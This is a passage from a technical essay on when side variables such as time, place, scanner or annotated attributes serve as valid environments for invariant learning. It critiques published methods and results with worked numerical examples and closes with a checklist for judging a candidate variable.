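Comparing label frequencies across values of the side variable is useful when the analyst knows that this variable is unrelated to the stable features, for instance because a lottery assigned images to sites. In that case, if the mechanism is the same everywhere, the label frequency must be too. A difference in label frequency therefore refutes the preserving condition, but equal frequencies do not confirm it.

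### Splitting on attributes unrelated to the label

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related method called TIVA, which needs no environment labels or side variable. TIVA learns to divide the data into environments using attributes that are independent of the label, then applies invariant risk minimization to those environments. Tan and colleagues prove that this can work under data conditions they describe as mild, and report that TIVA outperformed the methods they compared it with on several benchmarks.

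The idea fits the running example well if the images also show a feature, such as brightness, that depends only on the environment. Brightness is then jointly independent of shape and label, so the preserving condition holds, and the link between colour and label varies with brightness.

It is not enough for the variable to be independent of the label. For example, the reversed guidelines might have come with a new form whose layout is visible in the image. The layout would be independent of the label, but if we split the data by layout, the relation between shape and label would differ between the groups.

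Combinations of features can cause the same problem. In the pooled data of the running example, shape and colour agree in 67.5% of the images with each label, so whether they agree is independent of the label. But among images with shape 1, the chance of label 1 is 0.94 where colour agrees and 0.35 where it does not. Splitting on agreement gives penalties of 0.300 bits for shape and 0.099 bits for colour. Shape and colour together have no penalty because they determine the group, so the penalised method keeps both at every λ.

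The conditions in the proof therefore have to exclude cases like these, and pooled data cannot confirm that they do. For instance, a method that uses only features and labels learns the same predictor from Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, and that predictor fails on at least one of them. Tan and colleagues report good benchmark results, which suggest that their conditions suit the benchmarks. Whether the conditions suit a new dataset depends on how its attributes arose.

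Checking that the groups differ is an even weaker test. Guerrero Santillan (2023), in *A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning*, fits a decision tree that predicts the label from one feature, uses its branches as environments, and tests whether they differ. Invariant causal prediction then decides whether that feature is a cause. But the environments are a function of the feature, so feature sets tend to pass when they include it and fail when they don't, even if the feature is an effect of the label. In the running example, the procedure would identify colour as a cause. On three simple simulated datasets, the method found every causal link, with at most 4% false links. On two harder datasets, it found 73% and 60% of the links. Guerrero Santillan acknowledges that the method cannot determine the direction of a causal link.

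### Comparing the label with a model's prediction

The check in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, described earlier, takes the information a side variable gives about the label, subtracts the information it gives about an ordinary model's predictions, and passes the variable if nothing remains. That model uses all the features, so its predictions may depend on a spurious one. To show how much this matters, the table gives the remainder, in bits, when the prediction copies colour and when it copies shape, along with the true penalty on shape.

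| Side variable | Remainder, prediction copies colour | Remainder, prediction copies shape | Penalty on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's column | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Folders sorted by colour | −0.147 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Guideline change that reverses the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Site with more 1-shapes | 0.016 | −0.117 | 0 |

If the prediction copies shape, the check is right about three of the four variables. For the column and the folders, the remainder equals the penalty, because neither variable is related to shape except through the label. But ordinary training on the running example produces a model that follows colour. The check then passes the invalid folders, because they are more informative about colour than about the label, and gives a small false alarm for the valid site. To get the better results, the analyst would need a model that uses only the stable features, which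 brings back the original circularity.

The reversed guidelines pass the check in either case. The check compares two separate totals, so it cannot detect a side variable that changes how shape relates to label without changing how often each shape and each label occurs.

Overfitting is another problem because a flexible model can reproduce its training labels almost exactly. The environment then carries about the same information about the labels as about the predictions, so the remainder is near zero for any side variable, including the clerk's column. The check should therefore use predictions on data the model has not seen, but the paper reports estimates on the training split.

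The paper applies the check to four industrial datasets and finds remainders between −0.161 and 0 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It interprets these as consistent with a link that runs through the features. For two of the datasets the result could hardly have been different:

- **MetroPT-3**, with readings from a compressor, has environments that the researchers made by clustering the features. Such environments add nothing to the features, whichever of them are stable.
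- **Scania**, with records of truck failures, has environments made from the errors of a preliminary classifier. That construction uses the labels, as EIIL does. The environments reveal almost nothing about the label itself, so there is nothing to subtract from.

The most informative case uses gas-sensor readings, with the recorded batch as the environment. The mutual information between batch and label is 0.132 nats and the remainder is −0.003, so the predictions depend on the batch almost exactly as much as the labels do. We would see this result if the preserving condition held, but also if the model had learned features that drift with the batch.

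The paper also requires at least one feature, taken alone, to have 0.05 nats of mutual information with the environment, on the grounds that the penalty would otherwise have nothing to act on. The genuine environments in the running example would fail this requirement because shape and colour are each balanced in both environments, so neither alone is informative about the environment. The penalty on colour is still nonzero, at 0.014 bits.

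### What conditional independence tests require

An analyst who can name the stable features from subject knowledge avoids the circularity and can test the preserving condition as an ordinary hypothesis of conditional independence. The test can reject the condition but cannot confirm it, because it may miss a real violation. Suppose the analyst knows that shape is stable and that the guideline change from 80% to 70% is the only concern. With 100 images from each period, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the change about 63% of the time. With 500 from each, it would miss the change about 4% of the time.

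When the features are binary, the analyst can easily compare the groups at each feature value. With continuous features, few examples share a value, so the test must also use examples with similar values. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* cites a proof that, in the continuous case, no useful test can keep to its stated error rate without further assumptions. Each test the paper compares assumes that the label depends on the features in a fairly simple way, and some also assume that noise is added to the prediction rather than, say, multiplied by it.

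Each test also misses some changes. One kind of test predicts the label with and without the side variable and compares the accuracy. It misses a side variable that changes only the amount of noise, because the best prediction stays the same. Another kind fits one model to all the data and compares the distribution of its errors between groups. Suppose the label is 2X plus noise in one group and −X plus the same noise in another group of equal size, with X and the noise symmetric around zero. The pooled slope is 0.5, which leaves errors of 1.5X plus noise in one group and −1.5X plus noise in the other. These have identical distributions, so the test misses the change of sign. Checking whether the errors are correlated with X within each group would reveal it.

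In the paper's simulations, the tests kept the rate of false causes at about the intended 5%, but their power varied widely. On a scale where 1 means the method found exactly the true causes, the average score was at most about a third for a target with one cause and about a tenth for a target with three. For one target, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 lowered the score, because small errors in the fitted curves became statistically significant and led the tests to reject the true causes. If the tests reject every candidate set of causes in a large dataset, the side variable may therefore still be valid and the model imperfect, so analysts should try a more flexible model before they discard the variable.

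## Time, place, device and annotation examined

Tests can refute the conditions but not confirm them, so an analyst has to judge a side variable mainly by how its values came about. The table lists the likely arrows for four common kinds of side variable, where Y is the label, X is the features and Z is the side variable.

| Side variable | Arrows that make it useful | Arrows that break the preserving condition | Example of a break |
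|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Z → X | Z → Y | prices or label definitions change |
| Place | Z → X | Z → Y | local conditions missing from the records |
| Device | Z → X | Y → Z, or a hidden cause of both | staff choose the machine to suit the patient |
| Annotation | Z → X, or a shared cause with X | Y → Z | the annotated attribute is an effect of the label |

### Time: house prices by year of construction

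Lin and colleagues predicted house prices from 17 variables, such as the number of bedrooms. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950, tested on houses built from 1950 to 2000, and used the construction year as the side variable. The year can affect the price directly, because buyers may pay for a period style or expect repairs that no other variable records. Lin and colleagues therefore normalized prices among houses built in the same year and predicted the normalized price.

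This removes differences in price level between years, but it can create another problem. Suppose each square metre adds 2 to the price in every year, and houses average 100 square metres in 1910 and 120 in 1940. A house of 110 square metres is then 20 above the average price for 1910 and 20 below the average for 1940. The same floor area now corresponds to a different normalized price in each year, although the value of a square metre never changed. Subtracting each year's average from the floor area as well would fix this, as anchor regression does at γ = 0. Lin and colleagues describe normalizing only the prices.

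Normalization also does not remove changes in a feature's effect. If a garage adds more to the price of a 1940 house than to the price of a 1910 house, the year still fails the preserving condition.

The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Method | Source of the environments | Training error | Average test error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
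| Invariant risk minimization | five ten-year blocks | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| HRM | inferred without the side variable | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| HRM | inferred, with the year supplied | 0.319 | 0.422 | 0.587 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | learned split on the year | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

HRM is another method that alternates between inferring environments and learning stable features. Lin and colleagues conclude that supplying the year made HRM worse, but it raised the worst test error and not the average.

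The learned split gave the best test results, but its training error was twice that of ordinary training. Invariant risk minimization was also given the year, in ten-year blocks, and its worst error was no better than that of ordinary training. The gain therefore depended on how the method used the year as well as on the year itself. Lin and colleagues also list the construction year among the 17 predictors. Any set of features that includes the side variable automatically meets the preserving condition, so the experiment cannot show that the method separated stable features from spurious ones. The experiment covers one dataset and one division into old and new houses, and Lin and colleagues report no measure of spread.

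Time can also separate rival explanations without a learned split. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* recounts an argument about why fertility fell in Iran. One theory attributes the decline to economic growth, which took off in 1955, and another to the spread of new ideas, mostly in 1967 and later. Fertility had already begun to fall measurably by 1959, so a model based on ideas alone predicts the decline too late. The argument assumes that the same mechanism operated throughout, which is the preserving condition for time.

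### Place: fertility across continents

The fertility study in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* uses six continents as environments and nine country statistics as possible causes. No single statistic appeared in every set that passed the invariance test, but each of those sets contained infant mortality or under-five mortality.

The paper then reports what the accepted models predict if child mortality changes. Changing each mortality rate separately, starting from Nigeria's 1993 figures, had no consistent effect on predicted fertility, because some accepted models do not use infant mortality and others do not use under-five mortality. When both rates changed together, every accepted model predicted higher fertility at higher mortality. Setting both rates in African countries to their European averages lowered predicted fertility in most of those countries.

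These predictions rely on the continent having no direct effect on fertility. The paper calls the choice debatable and mentions variables that the data lack, such as measures of changing ideas about family size. It partly checks the assumption by leaving out one continent at a time, fitting the models on the other five, and predicting the change in log fertility rate between 1973 and 2008 for each country left out. The table shows how often the prediction intervals contained the true change.

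| Intended coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest on all nine statistics | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Average change on the other continents | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The random forest's (an average of many decision trees) predictions were far too confident. The accepted models' intervals contained the true value somewhat more often than intended, partly because combining the intervals of all the models produces wide ones. The simple average of the other continents did as well or better at the two highest levels, so the invariant models' advantage is clearest at the lower levels.

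The check can still miss a direct effect. Suppose fertility in one continent is always 20% higher than the statistics would predict. Its logarithm is then higher by the same amount in 1973 and 2008, so the effect cancels when we subtract one year from the other. The paper mentions that one could give each continent its own constant offset. This would make continent an acceptable environment label despite such an effect, but it would reduce the power to reject wrong sets, because a set would no longer have to explain the average differences between continents.

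### Place: land cover from satellites

Lin and colleagues classified each location's land cover into one of six classes, such as grassland, from a time series of satellite measurements. They tried two sets of side variables: latitude with longitude, and six climate variables averaged over time. The training data came from outside Africa and the final test data from Africa.

| Method | Accuracy in the training regions (%) | Accuracy in Africa (%) |
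|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary training with climate as extra features | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| EIIL, no side variable | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| Lin and colleagues' method, split on climate | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| Lin and colleagues' method, split on location | 72.2 | 66.1 |

Lin and colleagues say the result for climate is weaker because climate contains information about the label, which violates their conditions. This is plausible, because climate influences what grows in a place. The results for ordinary training are also consistent with this explanation, since climate helped a little in the training regions and hurt in Africa.

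This explanation is probably incomplete, however. Average climate is nearly a function of location, so if climate fails the preserving condition, location must fail it too. The small network that divides the data may have had difficulty reproducing climate zones from coordinates, and so produced splits that did less harm. The 3.6-point gap could also be due to chance, since the table has no error margins.

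Land cover causes the satellite signal, so the replacement condition applies, and forest has to look the same everywhere. The share of forest varies between regions, but Lin and colleagues describe no weighting by label frequency. Using location improved accuracy in Africa by 7.8 points over ordinary training, but this does not show that location met either version of the condition.

### Device: who chose the machine

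A scanner can change the image without changing the patient, so it seems to be an ideal side variable. Diaz and colleagues assume a graph in which the label produces both stable and unstable features, and the environment, such as a scanner, influences only the unstable ones. Under this graph, the scanner meets the preserving condition. But the graph has no arrow into the scanner, so it excludes the possibility that staff choose a machine because of the patient's condition.

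Hospitals often use a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. The share of ill patients therefore differs between portable and fixed machines, as it did between the two clinics in the earlier example of label shift.

Weighting by label frequency fixes this only if the choice of machine depends on the disease alone. Suppose instead that half of the patients with a lung disease have severe cases and half have mild ones, and that the disease often shows as a shadow on the image, whichever machine takes it.

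| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the portable machine | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Share with a shadow | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Severe cases make up 75% of the ill patients on the portable machine but 12.5% of those on the fixed one. Among ill patients, the shadow therefore appears in 82.5% of portable images and 64% of fixed images. The machine now fails both the preserving condition and the replacement condition for tasks where the label causes the features. An analyst who records severity can compare patients of equal severity.

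These numbers are invented and do not show how common the problem is. The date on which a hospital replaced its scanner may be a better variable. If every patient before that date had the old scanner and every patient after it had the new one, no patient's illness affected which scanner took the image. The analyst would still need to check that referral patterns and diagnostic criteria did not change at the same time. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point to recent research suggesting that causal methods may help in a similar case, predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system.

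### Annotation: seven facial attributes

Lin and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with annotated attributes, and arranged the data so that most of the women smile and most of the men do not. Gender is therefore the spurious feature, but their method did not receive the gender annotation. It could split the data on up to seven other attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes, and chubby.

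| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| Split on one attribute | 90.6 | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| Split on four attributes | 83.6 | 75.2 | 63.5 |
| Split on seven attributes | 83.1 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization, environments built with gender | 81.3 | 78.4 | 75.0 |

With seven attributes, the worst accuracy rose by almost 20 points and came within 8 points of the method that used the gender annotations. Lin and colleagues take this as support for their advice to supply as much valid side information as possible.

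High cheekbones are a doubtful choice, though, because smiling raises the cheeks, and an annotator may mark them as high for that reason. The attribute would then be an effect of the label. A smile can also change how the skin under the eyes looks. Lin and colleagues argue that attributes such as youth and eyeglasses probably provide little information about smiling, but this argument does not apply to cheekbones.

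A suspect attribute might still help because a bad split can put only a small penalty on features that predict the label well. This is an inference, not a result from the paper. The invariance penalty on a set of features can never exceed the loss of the shared predictor, because the separate predictors cannot have a loss below zero. In the running example, shape had a loss of 0.811 bits, so a bad split could put a large penalty on it. The shape of the mouth predicts a smile much better, so its penalty can only be small.

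Suppose the mouth matches the label in 95% of examples and cheekbones in 80%, while gender matches it in 65% of examples in one half of the data and 95% in the other. Another attribute shows which half each example is in.

| Features used | Loss (bits) | Penalty, split by halves | Penalty, split by cheekbones | Penalty, split by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.286 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Mouth and gender | 0.230 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.076 |

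With the halves alone, the method selects the mouth once λ exceeds about 1.7. With cheekbones alone, it keeps gender at every λ, because the pair has both the lower loss and the lower penalty. With both, it selects the mouth once λ exceeds about 2.9. Adding the invalid attribute raises the λ required but does not stop the method from selecting the mouth, because the valid attribute still exposes gender.

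The calculation allows the method to use all four combinations of half and cheekbones, whereas Lin and colleagues used two groups by default. Their search also chooses its split by reference to a model from ordinary training, which relied heavily on gender here. That favours attributes that reveal changes in the link between smiling and gender, and their inferred groups did differ in how often the two matched. An analyst could test the explanation by retraining without high cheekbones and bags under the eyes. The published results for one, four and seven attributes do not isolate the effect of either.

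### How often place and time change the label's relation to the features

The cases above are single experiments, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured such changes across many places in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Using five tables of census and traffic records, they trained a model in one place or year and split its loss of accuracy in other places or years into two parts. One part comes from a different mix of feature values, such as more older people, and the other from a different label distribution at the same feature values.

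Reweighting both datasets to a shared mix of feature values, one common in both places, separates a change in the mix of features from a change in the label's relation to them. The difference in the model's accuracy between the reweighted datasets measures the change in the label's relation to the features.

| Task | Change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
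| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, New York | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000, California | mostly younger to mostly older people (resampled) | 11.2 | 0% |

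Liu and colleagues chose these settings to cover a range of shifts. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test data, and a changed relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs, although the paper's introduction gives this share as 80%. Counting only large losses probably raises both figures, because it excludes places where the model still worked well.

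Changes over time look milder than changes of place in these results, and time was the only natural change dominated by a shift in the mix of feature values. But the evidence on time comes from a single task, so it is a weak basis for relying on time in general.

A changed relation between the label and all recorded features does not always mean that the label mechanism changed. In the running example, a model trained in environment 2 follows colour, which matches the label 90% of the time there, and its accuracy falls to 80% in environment 1. Under the shared mix, 8.6 of the 10 lost points count as a changed relation, although shape predicts the label equally well in both environments. Liu and colleagues' figures therefore equal changes in the label mechanism only if the features include all the relevant causes of the label and none of its effects. The income table has nine features, including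 age, education, occupation and working hours. Most of them plausibly come before income, so missing causes are a more likely problem there than effects of the label.

Liu and colleagues found one such missing cause. The model trained in California did worst in Puerto Rico on college-educated people in fields such as business, finance and education. They suspected language, because Spanish is dominant in Puerto Rico, and added a census variable for English proficiency. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same variable brought no significant improvement when they moved the model from California to South Dakota. Recording a missing cause can therefore make place usable as an environment label for one pair of locations but not for others.

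The relation between the features and the label was more stable across splits by sex and race, which many benchmarks use. It was largely the same for both groups in five such comparisons, where a model trained on the largest group made only slightly more errors in the smallest group than the best model trained on the smallest group. But a relation that hardly changes also reveals little about spurious features, so this result does not make sex or race a good side variable.

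A later paper, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), examined 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three of the census tables. It, too, attributes how often relations change in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders, and it adds that data from one place may reveal little about another. Both papers predict that the problem is rarer for images, because people looking at the same picture usually agree on its label. Neither tests this, and it does not apply to labels that come from a later diagnosis or laboratory test.

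### Whether causal features travel better

If the preserving condition held for the places and groups in ordinary tables, a model that uses only causes of the label should keep its accuracy better than one that uses everything. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features into several groups:

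- **Causal** features almost certainly influence the label, and reverse influence is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal** features include these, plus features that may influence the label or that influence it while it also influences them.
- **Anti-causal** features are effects of the label. Only five tasks had any.

For diabetes, the causal group contained education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group added obesity, diet and exercise, among others. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

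Models with all features had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains on all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features also beat those with only the smaller causal group on every task. On seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to the causal group did little more than predict the more common label. Their accuracy also fell at least as much in new domains as that of the models with all features, and significantly more on seven tasks. On all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

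On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and four related methods used the domains as environments but never improved on ordinary models with arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which also used the domains as environments, ran on six tasks and returned causes on only one.

Nastl and Hardt found an exception in a task about predicting whether pupils answer an exercise correctly. Removing the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new domains, even though the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. The skill's relation to the answer may differ between domains, but they do not explain the result.

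The results have at least two possible explanations. The label mechanism may change between domains, so that the causal features are not stable and the domain variable fails the preserving condition. Alternatively, the spurious features may change so little that dropping them throws away useful information, in which case the domain variable barely meets the distinguishing condition. Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables, but do not claim to contradict the theory itself. They draw a comparison with smaller classes, which may have raised achievement much more in Tennessee than in California.

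They also suggest that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, with every weight positive, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in the others. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but fails when they also depend on the label. In the running example, the test environment is a reweighting of the training environments, but the best rule for it predicts the opposite of the colour.

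*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of Nastl and Hardt's causal features change their relation to the label between domains, while some non-causal features have a stable relation to it. A model with all features then has the advantage of using the stable non-causal ones. The paper criticises the original study for not checking whether features were stable before including them, and concludes that the study shows where the assumptions of causal generalization fail, not whether causal predictors generalize better.

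The reply supports the first explanation, but a change in one feature's relation to the label is not enough to show that the mechanism changed. Suppose two binary causes, A and B, each raise the chance of label 1 by 0.3, from a base of 0.2, in every domain. Among people with A, the chance of label 1 is then 0.65 in a domain where half of them also have B, and 0.77 in a domain where 90% do. The relation between A and the label differs between these domains although the mechanism is the same, and a model that uses both causes would be correct in both. A test of the preserving condition therefore has to consider the causes together.

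Together, these studies suggest that place will often fail the preserving condition in social or economic tables unless the table also records the relevant local conditions. They provide much less evidence about scanners, cameras and periods. Comparable counts for those variables would require many datasets in which the reason for each change is known.

### Questions to put to a candidate variable

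The order matters, because the answers to the early questions can rule a variable out before any training.

1. Does the label cause the features that the model should rely on, or do they cause the label? The variable has to meet the replacement condition in the first case and the preserving condition in the second.
2. Could the label have influenced the recorded value? Find out who recorded it, when, and what they knew. If it could, as with cheekbones in photographs of smiles, look for a value fixed earlier.
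3. Who or what assigned each example to its value? A lottery or the replacement of a scanner for everyone is safer than a decision by staff who could see how ill the patient was. If staff did choose, record what guided them.
4. Did the same rule decide which examples entered the dataset at every value? If one site discarded more examples of one label, reweight its data or leave the site out.
5. When the features cause the label, what could make two examples with the same stable features get different labels at different values of the variable? Look for changes in prices, guidelines, traffic, language or care. Add a recorded reason as a feature. If the reason only moves the average of a numerical label, subtract the group averages from both the label and the features.
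6. Which feature is probably spurious, and how would the variable change its link with the label without acting through the stable features? If there is no plausible route, the variable may be no better than a coin toss. Invariant causal prediction also needs the variable to shift the causes of the label.
7. Would a coarser version avoid a known problem while keeping the useful variation? A year may be safer than a time stamp, but merging two hospitals can hide a difference between them.
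8. Will new data differ in the same ways as the recorded groups? Variation between scanners cannot prepare a model for a change in the definition of the disease.
9. What result would lead to rejecting the variable? Before training, name the features that should be stable and test whether they are. Then leave out each site or period in turn and compare the method with ordinary training on the data left out. A gain there is a reason to use the method, but it does not prove that the variable met the conditions.
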